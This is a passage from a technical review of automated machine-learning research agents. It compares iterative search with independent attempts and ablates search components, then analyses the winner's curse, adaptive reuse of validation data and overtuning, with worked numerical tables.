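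Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that the independent version in effect wastes seven of its eight GPUs, because it levels off at the score a search on one GPU eventually reaches. This criticism is fair for a three-day run but less so for short runs. Eight GPUs for 3 hours and one GPU for 24 hours both use 24 GPU-hours. On that budget, independent attempts scored 54.7 and the search on one GPU scored 56.8. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the independent attempts finished 21 hours earlier. The search on eight GPUs scored slightly higher than both, at 59.9.

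This experiment fixes the GPUs and the hours but not the number of candidates. A worker that starts from scratch must inspect the data again and write a new program before it can improve anything, so some of the search's advantage may come from not repeating this work. The independent version removes both inherited code and information from earlier scores, so the result doesn't show how much each contributes. Its workers still run code, read the output and fix their mistakes within an attempt, so the experiment doesn't test single-shot generation either. The 10.8 points measure the value of passing work from one attempt to the next, on top of whatever the agent learns within each attempt.

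### A case where independent attempts did as well

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion about iteration. The task was to write a program that finds DNA motifs, short patterns where certain proteins attach to DNA. The main measure is the chance that the discovered pattern ranks a real binding sequence above a control sequence, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

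Smith built an agent that follows the scientific method. It writes a hypothesis, predicts the score, changes the code, runs the test and compares the result with the prediction. One of its programs scored 0.842 on 132 datasets, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool for the task. Smith then preregistered a plan to test whether the method was responsible for the result, though later amendments added several versions of the agent.

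The test compared ten versions of the loop, most with some part of the method removed. Each version had ten runs of 15 scored attempts, all with GLM-4.7. For comparison, Smith collected independent one-shot attempts: 114 with the full agent's instructions and 88 with a stripped-down prompt. A simulation estimated best-of-15 performance by repeatedly drawing 15 of these attempts at random and keeping the best score. The scores that guided the loops came from 15 synthetic datasets.

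| Method | Average guiding score |
|---|---|
| One attempt, full instructions | 0.764 |
| One attempt, stripped-down prompt | 0.780 |
| Best of 15, either prompt | 0.846 |
| Loop with the full scientific method | 0.794 |
| Loop with the stripped-down prompt | 0.846 |
| Loop with a minimal prompt | 0.890 |

The cleanest comparison uses the stripped-down prompt, because the loop and the one-shot attempts had identical instructions. The loop averaged 0.8460 and best-of-15 averaged 0.8455, so iteration added almost nothing. The full scientific method did worse than independent attempts given the same instructions. Seven of the ten loops failed to beat best-of-15 with the stripped-down prompt.

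The minimal-prompt loop is the clear exception, as it beat both sets of independent attempts. Its agent received only the problem, the evaluation interface, a baseline program and its last attempt. But Smith never collected one-shot attempts with this prompt, so some of the loop's lead may come from the prompt rather than from iteration.

Most of the differences disappeared on the full benchmark of 53 real datasets. Smith scored 256 programs saved from the loops and 197 one-shot programs. The best scores were 0.8774 for a program from a loop, 0.8757 for a one-shot program, and 0.8740 for a program from the minimal-prompt loop.

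This near-tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because Smith used the full benchmark to find the best program in each group, and an agent would not have had those scores. The best one-shot program had a guiding score of only 0.802, well below what the best of 15 usually reaches, so an agent selecting by guiding score would almost certainly not have chosen it. Both methods produced an excellent program among hundreds, but an agent using either method might not have submitted it.

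The one-shot attempts also show that choosing by a proxy can go wrong without any iteration. Among the 114 programs written with the full instructions, the one with the highest guiding score did badly on the full benchmark. A random batch of 15 contains this program only about one time in eight. Larger batches contain it more often, and it is always selected when present. In the simulation, the selected program's average score on the full benchmark therefore fell as the batches grew. No program in the pool was written using another's score, so adaptive reuse cannot be the cause. The effect depends on this single bad program, though. The other 88 attempts included no similar program, and larger batches drawn from them helped until the gains levelled off.

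Iteration can take a search much further in the wrong direction. In one run, the score on the full benchmark rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then dropped to 0.699, while the guiding score climbed to the highest of any loop. Some other runs ended with nearly perfect guiding scores, but their programs found no motifs in real data.

Smith concludes that automated research consists of sampling from what the LLM learned in training, selecting the best results and recombining them. The evidence is too narrow for such a general claim because it covers only one model and one problem. People have studied that problem for decades, so the LLM may have known good solutions from the start. Smith accepts that loops might do better on other problems. The highest score on the full benchmark, 0.882, came from an evolutionary search with a program called CodeEvolve. Two repeats of that search reached only 0.805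 and 0.702, so it is hard to tell whether the high score was due to the search method or luck.

### Which budgets were equal

None of these experiments held candidates, GPU time and tokens fixed together.

| Comparison | Scored candidates | GPU time | LLM tokens | Data for the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Equal | Nearly equal | Not fixed | The validation data that guided the search |
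| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | Not fixed | Equal | Not fixed | Held-out test data |
| Smith | Equal | Not fixed | Not fixed | Guiding data for the averages; the full benchmark for the best programs |

Token use matters most in the motif study, where a one-shot attempt used about 1 million tokens, a run of the minimal-prompt loop used about 7 million, and a run of the full scientific method used 111 million. With equal tokens, the minimal-prompt loop would be compared with the best of only seven independent attempts. The full method would be compared with the best of about 111, and it already did worse than the best of 15. Matching tokens would therefore make the full method look even worse and the minimal-prompt loop look better.

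Differences in how much work is lost by starting over may also explain part of the disagreement. A motif program is short and quick to test, so an independent attempt loses little by starting from scratch. In a Kaggle competition, a fresh start can discard hours of data preparation and training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the search by Si and colleagues beat best-of-N even though no candidate inherited another's code. Its advantage had to come from what GPT-5 read about earlier ideas.

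## What makes the search gain more or less

Comparing a search with best-of-N shows what the whole loop adds, but not which part is responsible. To separate the parts, researchers use ablations, in which they remove or replace only one component and run the agent again. Toledo and colleagues did this on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, with 24 hours and one H200 GPU per run and up to 20 runs per competition. Most of the ablations used the open model DeepSeek R1.

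### Operators, search policies and memory

They first kept AIDE's operators and changed its search policy. Monte Carlo tree search did about as well as greedy search, whether the bonus for rarely visited branches was zero, moderate or large. Evolutionary search did not improve results either. Removing AIDE's memory of past attempts also barely changed the medal rate.

Toledo and colleagues next kept the greedy policy but replaced AIDE's operators with their own AIRA operators, which raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. Tree search with the AIRA operators reached about 47%. They conclude that AIDE's operators were the bottleneck. This is plausible because a search policy only determines where to apply an operator. If the operator keeps producing similar small changes, visiting a neglected branch doesn't help much.

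| What changed | LLM | Medal rate before | Medal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search policy, with AIDE's operators | DeepSeek R1 | 39.8% | Little change |
| Operators, with greedy search | DeepSeek R1 | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| Greedy to tree search, with AIRA's operators | DeepSeek R1 | 45.5% | About 47% |
| Software and hardware, with AIDE itself unchanged | o1-preview | 35.2% | 45.9% |

The improvement from greedy to tree search could easily be due to chance. With 20 runs in each of 22 competitions, a medal rate near 45% has a standard error of up to 2.4 points. When Toledo and colleagues switched to OpenAI's o3, the two policies won medals about equally often. The ranking of the policies also changed over the day. All of them performed similarly after ten hours and differed clearly only after 19, so a different policy could have ranked first in a shorter test.

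The gain from the operators is larger but harder to interpret, because the ablation changed several things at once. The AIRA operators differ from AIDE's in their memory and the complexity they request, and they also tell the LLM to reason before it answers. The LLM wrote about twice as many tokens with them, so extra reasoning alone might account for much of the gain.

The biggest jump in the table came when Toledo and colleagues ran an unchanged agent, AIDE with o1-preview, in their own software, AIRA-dojo. It won medals in 45.9% of attempts, compared with 35.2% in the original results from Chan and colleagues. More reliable software and a faster GPU may both have contributed.

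### Whether varied ideas help

Audran-Reiss and colleagues thought that agents might be held back by a lack of variety in their ideas. They looked at the first drafts of each search, at most five, and recorded the type of model each draft planned to train, such as a set of decision trees or a neural network for images. They summarised the mix by its Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of drafts that plan architecture i. If every draft plans the same architecture, H is 0. If the drafts are spread evenly over four architectures, H is 2.

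Agents with more varied plans won more medals across 11,000 runs with six LLMs on all 75 competitions. This correlation is weak evidence by itself that variety helps, because the stronger LLMs, which had more varied plans, probably also write better code. The three stronger LLMs averaged 3.5 architectures in their first five drafts, compared with 2.8 for the three weaker ones.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Audran-Reiss and colleagues changed the prompts of two AIRA agents to ask for similar ideas, and ran each version ten times on the 22 Lite competitions. The share of competitions in which an agent's drafts used at most two architectures rose from 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell by 6.9 points with greedy search and 8.4 with tree search.

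About half of this loss came from two competitions on rewriting text as it would be spoken. The agents with less variety kept trying to use a language model called T5 and kept running out of time. The ordinary agents sometimes failed with T5 as well, but they had other plans to fall back on. Much of the benefit of variety was therefore insurance against ideas that the agent could not implement. (The new prompts also stopped varying the complexity of the ideas, so the loss may not be due to variety alone.)

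*FML-bench* seems to contradict this result. It compares six agents on 18 research tasks, with three runs per task and 100 experiments per run, all using GPT-5.4. Each agent keeps its own way of deciding what to try, but all six use the same code editor and software for running experiments. The main score is the improvement over a working baseline on held-out data, as a fraction of the metric's full range. Autoresearch, a simple greedy agent, averaged 0.192, and The AI Scientist v2, a much more elaborate tree-search agent, averaged 0.193. The variety of an agent's code had no association with its final improvement (rank correlation 0.012).

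The near-tie between greedy and tree search is limited evidence about the search policies themselves, because the six agents also differ in their prompts and memory. A single privacy task also has a large effect on the averages. The three leading agents scored between 0.48 and 0.58 on it, and the other three scored 0.03 or less. Leaving it out halves Autoresearch's lead over AIRA's tree search, from 0.06 to 0.03.

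The two leaders also did well on different tasks. In one image-learning task, for example, the AI Scientist v2 improved the baseline by 0.113 and Autoresearch by only 0.003. The benchmark's creators suggest that greedy search works well when many small changes help, and stalls when few do. They built an agent that averaged 0.208 by starting greedily and opening several branches once it stopped improving. But they designed it after studying the other six agents' results and tested it on the same 18 tasks, so the explanation still needs to be tested on new tasks.

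The studies disagree about variety mostly because they measure it differently. Audran-Reiss and colleagues counted the kinds of model an agent planned before it had seen any score. *FML-bench* converts the full code at each working step into a list of numbers, groups similar versions, and divides the number of groups by the number of steps. Its averages correspond to roughly three to seven groups per run. This measure covers the whole search, and it can treat two versions of one idea as different if their code differs enough.

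The starting points differ too. A Kaggle agent begins with nothing and may end without a valid submission, whereas an agent in *FML-bench* begins with working code and has less need to guard against that outcome. The correlation also pools tasks whose typical improvements range from about 0.01 to 0.9, and such large differences can hide an effect within each task. Varied first plans can therefore be useful even if spreading later changes across many kinds of code is not.

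### Choosing a design or tuning its settings

An agent that produces many candidates may only be making fairly simple changes, such as adjusting the learning rate. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments to see whether agents do more than this. Two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, spent 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. Li notes that leading models had mostly tuned settings on MLGym, an earlier benchmark.

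Li reaches the opposite conclusion. In 838 experiments completed after people had fixed several bugs, the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores and the settings explained 6%. But the agents had tried some architectures far more often than others, and with ten experiments per architecture, the share explained by architecture fell to 50%. Most of it came from the choice of the pretrained network that turns video frames into numbers. Among experiments with the best such network, V-JEPA 2, the choice of the next component explained 3.5% of the variation.

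The percentages also answer a slightly different question from the one Li asks. They show how much a choice affects the score, not how well the agents made it. Adding a hopeless architecture to the mix would increase the share explained by architecture without making the search any better. The agents also chose mainly from a menu of six pretrained networks, so random search would find V-JEPA 2 quickly. (They did go beyond the menu at least once, by combining three of the networks, and one version came tenth overall.)

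Li compared the agents directly with random search. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985 and the best random configuration scored 0.965. A lead of 0.02 would be useful, but both scores are hard to reconcile with the 0.9245 that Li reports as the campaign's best validation score.

Li attributes most of the improvement over the full 27 days to bug fixes. One bug made the software score 8,730 experiments on contaminated test data. Another made it ignore the agents' choice of loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. As people fixed four bugs, the best score rose from 0.848 to 0.925. No search policy can correct for bugs like these, because the agents were reading results from experiments that differed from the ones they had requested.

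### Diminishing returns

Even with correct code, improvements become harder to find as the search continues. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) studied public logs from AutoSOTA, a system that starts with the code of a published paper and tries to improve its results. In the first two rounds, 70% of changes helped, and those changes had a mean gain of 3.6%. From the sixth round onwards, 43% helped, with a mean gain of 0.3%. AutoSOTA discards changes that fail, so they count as zero gain, and the average gain per experiment fell from about 2.5% to 0.13%, a factor of almost 20. The early plateau in Claude Sonnet's search on the mathematics problem fits the same pattern.

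Even 43% may be too high. Ji and Ding count a change as a success if it raises the score at all, so some of the late successes may be due to chance.

As a run progresses, LLMs also become worse at predicting which changes will work. Ji and Ding gave an LLM pairs of proposed changes and asked which would do better. In most pairs, one change had helped and the other had not. They asked about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted only consistent answers. Early in a run, 82.8% of these answers were correct. After three or more successful changes, only 56.9% were, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. Yet the LLM answered consistently more often, in 85% of pairs compared with 76% early on.

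Memory helped here, especially when it was selective. Accuracy on the late pairs was 70.8% with the full history of earlier attempts and 83.5% with only the few most similar attempts and their outcomes. This may help explain why removing AIDE's unselective memory made so little difference.

Ji and Ding then used these judgments in a live search. They gave the agent 100 experiments to improve the training of a small language model, and repeated each version five times.

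| How the agent chose its next experiment | Mean improvement |
|---|---|
| Propose one idea and run it | 7.1% |
| Propose several and run the first | 6.9% |
| Propose several and run the one judged best | 8.4% |
| The same, with a memory of similar attempts | 10.7% |

Having more ideas did not help until the LLM compared them. The final version also did better than the basic loop on an image task and a forecasting task. However, these budgets count only training runs, not the 20 extra LLM calls needed each time to rank five ideas. The language-model gains were measured on the same validation score that guided the search, so they may be too high.

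### Predicting results without running the experiment

An agent that could predict every result would not need experiments. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, measured how close current models come. They collected and ran 288 ideas for eight MLE-bench Lite competitions, then had five LLMs predict each new score from the task, the current code and its score, the idea, and the exact change to the code.

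Claude Opus 5.5 was the best predictor. It got the direction of the change right for 82% of ideas, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning they accounted for about half of the variation in the results. Its R² ranged from 0.39 on identifying dog breeds to 0.94 on classifying toxic comments. The weakest model, Kimi K3, had an overall R² of 0.13. All five models underestimated large changes. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations.

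Bansal and colleagues use a simple model to estimate from R² how much the idea ranked highest will gain. If predictions and results follow a bell-shaped distribution, that idea achieves on average √R² of the best idea's gain over the average idea. For Opus 5.5 that is √0.49, or 70%, without running any of the candidates first. But the average idea may itself lower accuracy. Suppose it lowers accuracy by 2 points and the best idea raises it by 2. The chosen idea then gains on average 70% of the 4 points between them, or 2.8 points, which puts it 0.8 points above the current program.

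Results are probably harder to predict in a real search than in this test. To get a balanced mix of results, Bansal and colleagues asked for ideas that would worsen the score in half of the cases, whereas a research agent chooses among ideas that are all meant to help. They also started from programs near the middle of the leaderboard, where large improvements are still available. The drop that Ji and Ding found late in a search suggests that predictions are least reliable when improvements are scarce, which is also when wasting an experiment matters most.

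### Comparing agents with expert researchers

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments and learn from the results, separately from how well they write code. The model describes each experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent implements it, runs it and reports back. Each of the eight tasks has a budget of 40 GPU-hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. The model sees validation scores, but the final results come from a hidden test set.

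The main measure is the compute multiplier, the GPU-hours an expert needs to reach a given test score divided by the GPU-hours the model needs. If an expert finishes with a certain score after 40 GPU-hours and a model reaches that score after 17.4, the multiplier is 2.3. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier for newer models such as Opus 5.5 comes from comparing them with Opus 5.0 and then converting the result into expert units. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and one with an expert cost $9,123.

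A multiplier of 2.3 does not mean the final result was 2.3 times as good. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, measured as improvement over a weak baseline, have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Diminishing returns can explain this difference. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a tiny improvement, a model with a slightly better method can match the expert's final score in half the time.

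The strongest submissions also did not depend on new inventions. Jaffe and Sherburn had an LLM classify 540 submissions from 18 models, and it labeled none as having a component new to the literature. The better runs mostly combined known methods, while the weaker ones mostly tuned existing recipes. Like the better runs, the experts' submissions mostly combined known methods (72%), while 20% tuned a recipe and 8% modified a component.

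To test how much the models relied on the validation score, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that hid the score, the validation data and the scoring rule. The models could still run experiments, and in almost every run they built their own test of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, but both suggest that a clear score roughly doubles what an agent gains from its experiments.

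More reasoning may replace some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments instead of waiting, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run early. It used compute an estimated 1.38 times as efficiently, but the confidence interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. Total cost rose by 53%.

Models were worse than the experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it had little basis for telling a better method from a lucky run.

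## Why the best validation score overstates performance

Repeating an experiment, as the strongest experts in *TasteVal* did, shows how much of a score depends on luck in training, but not how much depends on which items are in the validation set, because both runs use the same items. The error from the choice of validation items averages out to zero over many validation sets if an agent commits to a program before scoring it, but is positive on average if the agent picks the program because it scored highest, an effect called the winner's curse.

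### How large the bias is

A candidate's validation score can be written as

x = θ + ε,

where θ is its true performance and ε is the error from using a finite sample. For accuracy on n items, the error has a standard error of e = √(θ(1 − θ)/n).

Suppose an agent writes K candidates that all have a true accuracy of exactly 80%, and scores each on 1,000 items. The standard error of each score, e, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. If the errors are independent, picking the best candidate amounts to taking the largest of K draws from a bell curve centred on 80%. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, write κ for the average number of standard errors by which the largest draw exceeds the centre. The best score therefore overstates true accuracy by κ × e on average.

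| Candidates | κ | Inflation with 1,000 items | Inflation with 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.2 points | 1.0 points |

The agent's best score so far would climb quickly and then flatten, from about 81.3% after 4 candidates to 82.2% after 16 and 83.2% after 100. The agent would report that last score, although none of its programs is better than the first. A search that finds real improvements with diminishing returns produces the same curve, so the curve's shape is not evidence that the agent learned anything.

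Inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. For large K, κ is close to √(2 ln K), so going from 100 candidates to 10,000 only raises κ from 2.51 to 3.85. The size of the validation set has a stronger effect because the error shrinks as 1/√n. An agent with 100 candidates and 1,000 items could halve its inflation by using 4,000 items. To halve it by searching less, the agent would have to stop after about six candidates.

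### When some candidates really are better

The effect is also known outside machine learning. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The expected shortfall is smaller when the options differ more in true value, because the choice then depends less on chance.

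Their original figures made it fall too quickly. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the mistake to their simulation and published new values for three options whose true values are evenly spaced:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 (originally 0.22) | 73% |
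| 2 | 0.21 (originally 0.05) | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 (originally 0.00) | 98% |

The gaps between programs' true accuracies and the disappointment, meaning the amount by which the winner's score overstates its true accuracy, are both measured in standard errors. If three programs had true accuracies 1.26 points apart and were scored on about 1,000 items, the winner's score would therefore be about 0.7 points too high.

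An agent doesn't know the true gaps, but it can reason about their typical size. Suppose the candidates' true performance follows a bell curve with mean m and variance s², and the measurement error has variance e². A candidate that scores x then has an expected true performance of

m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (x − m).

On average, only the share s²/(s² + e²) of its lead over the mean is real. Pulling a score towards the mean in this way is called shrinkage, and it is a simple case of the Bayesian adjustment that Smith and Winkler recommend. For the best of 16 candidates on 1,000 items, with e at 1.26 points, the formula gives:

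| Typical true difference, s | Measured lead over the mean | Real part | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 points | 0 | 2.2 points |
| 0.63 points | 2.5 points | 0.5 points (20%) | 2.0 points |
| 1.26 points | 3.2 points | 1.6 points (50%) | 1.6 points |
| 2.53 points | 5.0 points | 4.0 points (80%) | 1.0 points |

The three X-ray programs scored 85%, 87% and 83% on 200 images. The variance of these scores is 4, while sampling error alone would give about 6.4 if the errors were independent. The scores thus provide no evidence of any true difference, and full shrinkage would put program B at 85.0% rather than 87.0%. Its accuracy on the 5,000 test images was 84.6%. (Three scores are too few to estimate s² well, so the close match is partly luck.)

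Shrinkage corrects the reported score but usually doesn't change which candidate the agent picks. If the same m, s and e apply to every candidate, all scores move towards the mean by the same proportion, and B still comes first. The order changes only if the agent has reason to trust some scores more than others, for instance because it tested one program on fewer items.

### Similar candidates share their luck

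The errors in the first table are independent, which is a worst case for a given number of equally good candidates. Real candidates tend to fail on the same difficult items, particularly when the agent made one by editing another. If the validation set contains many easy items, all the scores go up together. This shared luck does not affect which candidate scores highest, and it averages to zero across fresh validation sets.

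If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two candidates, the inflation among equally good ones falls to

κ × e × √(1 − ρ).

The correlation depends on how often one candidate is right where another is wrong. For two unrelated programs with 80% accuracy, exactly one is right on 32% of items. If that figure is only 8% for two versions of one program, then ρ is 0.75 and the inflation is halved, from 2.2 points to 1.1 for the best of 16 candidates on 1,000 items.

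Small edits therefore produce less inflation, but usually smaller real differences too. The choice is more reliable when s is large compared with the part of the error that the candidates don't share.

### Keeping only the changes that raise the score

Many agents compare each new program with the current one and keep it if it scores higher. Hu and Tang point out that this filter adds its own bias, which is worst when most proposals are harmful.

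If a current program and a modified one differ in correctness on 16% of 1,000 items, the measured gain has a standard error of √(0.16/1,000), again 1.26 points. A change that really lowers accuracy by 1.26 points will still appear to help about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured gain overstates the true change by 1.53 standard errors on average, or 1.9 points. With only one candidate, this bias comes entirely from ignoring the cases in which the change looked bad.

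The next table assumes that every helpful change adds 1.26 points and every harmful one costs 1.26 points.

| Proposals that help | Accepted changes that are harmful | Mean measured gain of accepted changes | Mean true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | +1.5 points | +0.9 points |
| 10% | 63% | +1.0 points | −0.3 points |
| None | 100% | +0.7 points | −1.3 points |

In the middle row, the agent logs a series of successes while the program slowly gets worse. The same shrinkage formula suggests a stricter rule, which is to keep a change only if its measured gain exceeds −μ × e²/s², where μ is the average true effect of a proposal. If the average proposal lowers the true score by 1 point, the measured gain has to exceed 1 point when s equals e, and 4 points when s is half of e. The agent needs decent estimates of μ and s to use this rule, and a short run gives it little data for either.

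### When earlier scores shape later candidates

So far, the scores have been used only to choose which candidate to keep. Using them to shape new candidates as well, which is called adaptive reuse, can produce far more inflation. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on a competition leaderboard.

Suppose a leaderboard uses 10,000 cases whose yes-or-no labels are coin flips, so every method's true accuracy is 50%. An attacker submits 900 lists of random guesses. Each list scores close to 50%, with a standard error of 0.5 points. If the attacker keeps only the best list, the winner's curse will raise the reported score to about 51.6%.

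The attacker can do much better by using all 900 scores:

1. Reverse every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, so that each list is now right slightly more than half the time.
2. For each case, take the answer that most of the 900 lists give.
3. Submit the result as list number 901.

After the reversals, the lists average about 50.4% on the leaderboard's cases. A typical case therefore gets about 453.6 correct votes out of 900, with a standard deviation of 15, and the majority is right for about 59.5% of cases. On new cases, the majority is still right half the time. Blum and Hardt's version discards the weak lists instead of reversing them. With these numbers, its majority would be right for about 56.7% of the leaderboard's cases. They simulated this version with 4,000 leaderboard labels and 8,000 others, and the final list's accuracy stayed near 50% on the others.

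All 900 random lists existed before the attacker saw a score, so a single round of adaptation is enough to produce a large error. For candidates fixed in advance, a standard bound guarantees with 95% probability that none of the 900 scores is off by more than 2.3 points. The score of list 901 is off by 9.5 points. The bound does not cover this list because the attacker built it from the errors in the other 900 scores.

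With k submissions and n cases, the error from picking the best fixed candidate grows in proportion to √(log k / n), while that from the majority vote grows in proportion to √(k/n) until the score nears its maximum.

| Random lists, k | Score of the best list | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| 900 | 51.6% | 59.5% |
| 3,600 | 51.8% | 68.4% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% |

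An honest analyst can make the same mistake. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) points out that standard statistical theory assumes analysts choose their hypotheses before seeing the data, but in practice people use earlier results to choose the next analysis. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates a routine example. The data had 10,000 variables and a label, all random, with 10,000 cases for training and 10,000 for validation. The analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, and scored it on the same validation set. The reported accuracy was over 63%, but the true accuracy was 50%.

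Although each step looks reasonable, the analyst used the same held-out data to check every variable and then to judge the combination. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation would not have solved the problem. An agent takes a similar risk when it trains many models, keeps those with good validation scores, averages their predictions and scores the average on the same validation items.

The score of such an average would normally be much less inflated than that of the random lists. Real models make many of the same mistakes, which leaves fewer independent errors to combine, and their predictions also carry real information about the labels. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The top 50 submissions did slightly worse on the public leaderboard than on the private one, which is the opposite of overfitting, and random differences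 between the splits could explain the gap. The attack therefore illustrates a worst case of adaptive reuse rather than its usual effect.

It also explains why limiting feedback can help. Blum and Hardt's Ladder reveals a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) bounds the error by the length of the shortest description of what the agent learned from the validation set.

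### When more searching makes the result worse

If all candidates come from the same bell curve, trying more of them raises the winner's expected true performance or leaves it unchanged, even though the reported score becomes more inflated. An inflated score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent searched too long. Expected true performance can fall only if later candidates differ from earlier ones in some way that the score misses.

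Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that tuning a model's settings step by step can overfit the validation score. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 cases each and tuned a classifier on each one to reduce its cross-validation error. That error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell only at first and began to rise after about 30 to 40 steps, because later adjustments mostly fitted the classifier to quirks of the 64 cases.

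Cawley and Talbot also compared a simple classifier with a more flexible one on 13 standard problems. The flexible version had a separate setting for every input variable and could imitate the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. But it did significantly better on only one problem and significantly worse on most. On a heart-disease dataset, the flexible version had the better selection score but a test error of 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple one. Cawley and Talbot conclude that the harm from overfitting the selection score is often as large as the difference in performance between competing algorithms.

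A validation score that is wrong by the same amount for every candidate still ranks them correctly, but a very noisy score may misrank them even if it is right on average. In one experiment, increasing the validation set from 64 to 256 cases made the chosen settings cluster more tightly around the best ones.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines the loss caused by a misleading validation score. At any point in a search, the leader is the candidate with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the leader's test error minus the lowest test error of any leader up to that point. Relative overtuning divides this difference by the largest improvement in test error that any leader achieved over the first candidate.

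Suppose three successive leaders have true accuracies of 80%, 84% and 83%. The search gained 4 points and then lost 1, so relative overtuning is 1/4, or 0.25. If the last leader's accuracy were 79%, relative overtuning would be 5/4, or 1.25. Any value above 1 means the final leader is worse than the first.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven large collections of tuning runs to find out how common overtuning is. They excluded the 38.5% of runs in which the test score never improved by more than 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and about 10% had relative overtuning above 1.

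The 10% figure makes the problem seem worse than it is. A search that gains 0.2 points and then loses 0.3 counts as severe overtuning, even though hardly anyone would notice the loss. The test scores are also noisy, so the lowest of several test errors is likely to be too low, which makes overtuning look more common. But some collections had severe overtuning in more than 15% of runs.

One collection allowed a closer look, with 14,400 random searches of 500 attempts each:

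- Having 5,000 cases instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by about 47%.
- Five rounds of five-fold cross-validation cut the odds by about 38%, compared with a single split that held out 20% of the data.
- CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, had about five times the odds of a simple linear method.
- Longer searches had more overtuning, but the effect levelled off.

The same analysis suggests that the formula for independent, equally good candidates can greatly overestimate the inflation. With 500 cases, a single split leaves 100 for validation. If 500 independent candidates all had 80% accuracy, the best validation score would be about 12 points too high. In Schneider and colleagues' fitted model, the inflation for the linear method is only about 3 points, or 0.5 points with 5,000 cases. The candidates differed only in a few settings, so they shared most of their errors.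 Retraining the winner on all the data before the test also raised its test score, which narrowed the gap between the validation and test scores.

Using earlier scores to choose new settings did not clearly worsen overtuning. HEBO and SMAC3, which both do this, had slightly higher odds of overtuning than random search, but when it occurred it was about a quarter smaller. HEBO also found slightly better settings. Both methods fit a smooth curve through the scores, which may keep them from relying too much on a single lucky result. An LLM that reads a list of scores does not have this protection built in.

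A change to the validation protocol can lead to a better final model and also inflate its validation score more. Giving every candidate a new random split made overtuning slightly more common overall. But in searches that scored each candidate on a single held-out split with ROC AUC, a ranking measure, it reduced the odds of overtuning by about 23% and led to better final models, while inflation of the validation score rose by 5.5 points. New splits make the errors in the candidates' scores less alike, so the luckiest score is further from true performance, but a single unrepresentative split can't mislead the whole search.

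### Assumptions that research agents break

Tuning programs search a fixed list of settings and use human-written scoring code. A research agent has more freedom, so the formulas are only a rough guide to how much its best validation score overstates performance.

The estimates above assume that real differences between candidates stay about the same size. But Ji and Ding found that typical gains shrink more than tenfold during a run, while the validation set stays the same. If the spread of real differences (s) falls from 1.26 points to 0.13 and the spread of measurement error (e) stays at 1.26, the share of a measured lead that is real drops from 50% to 1%. Late improvements therefore deserve much more doubt than early ones of the same measured size.

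The candidates may also not follow a bell curve. Hu and Tang found that LLMs rewriting their own instructions occasionally produced disastrous proposals. A few of these make s² large, so the shrinkage formula shrinks the top candidate's score only slightly, as if it were reliable, even if the best ten candidates are practically identical.

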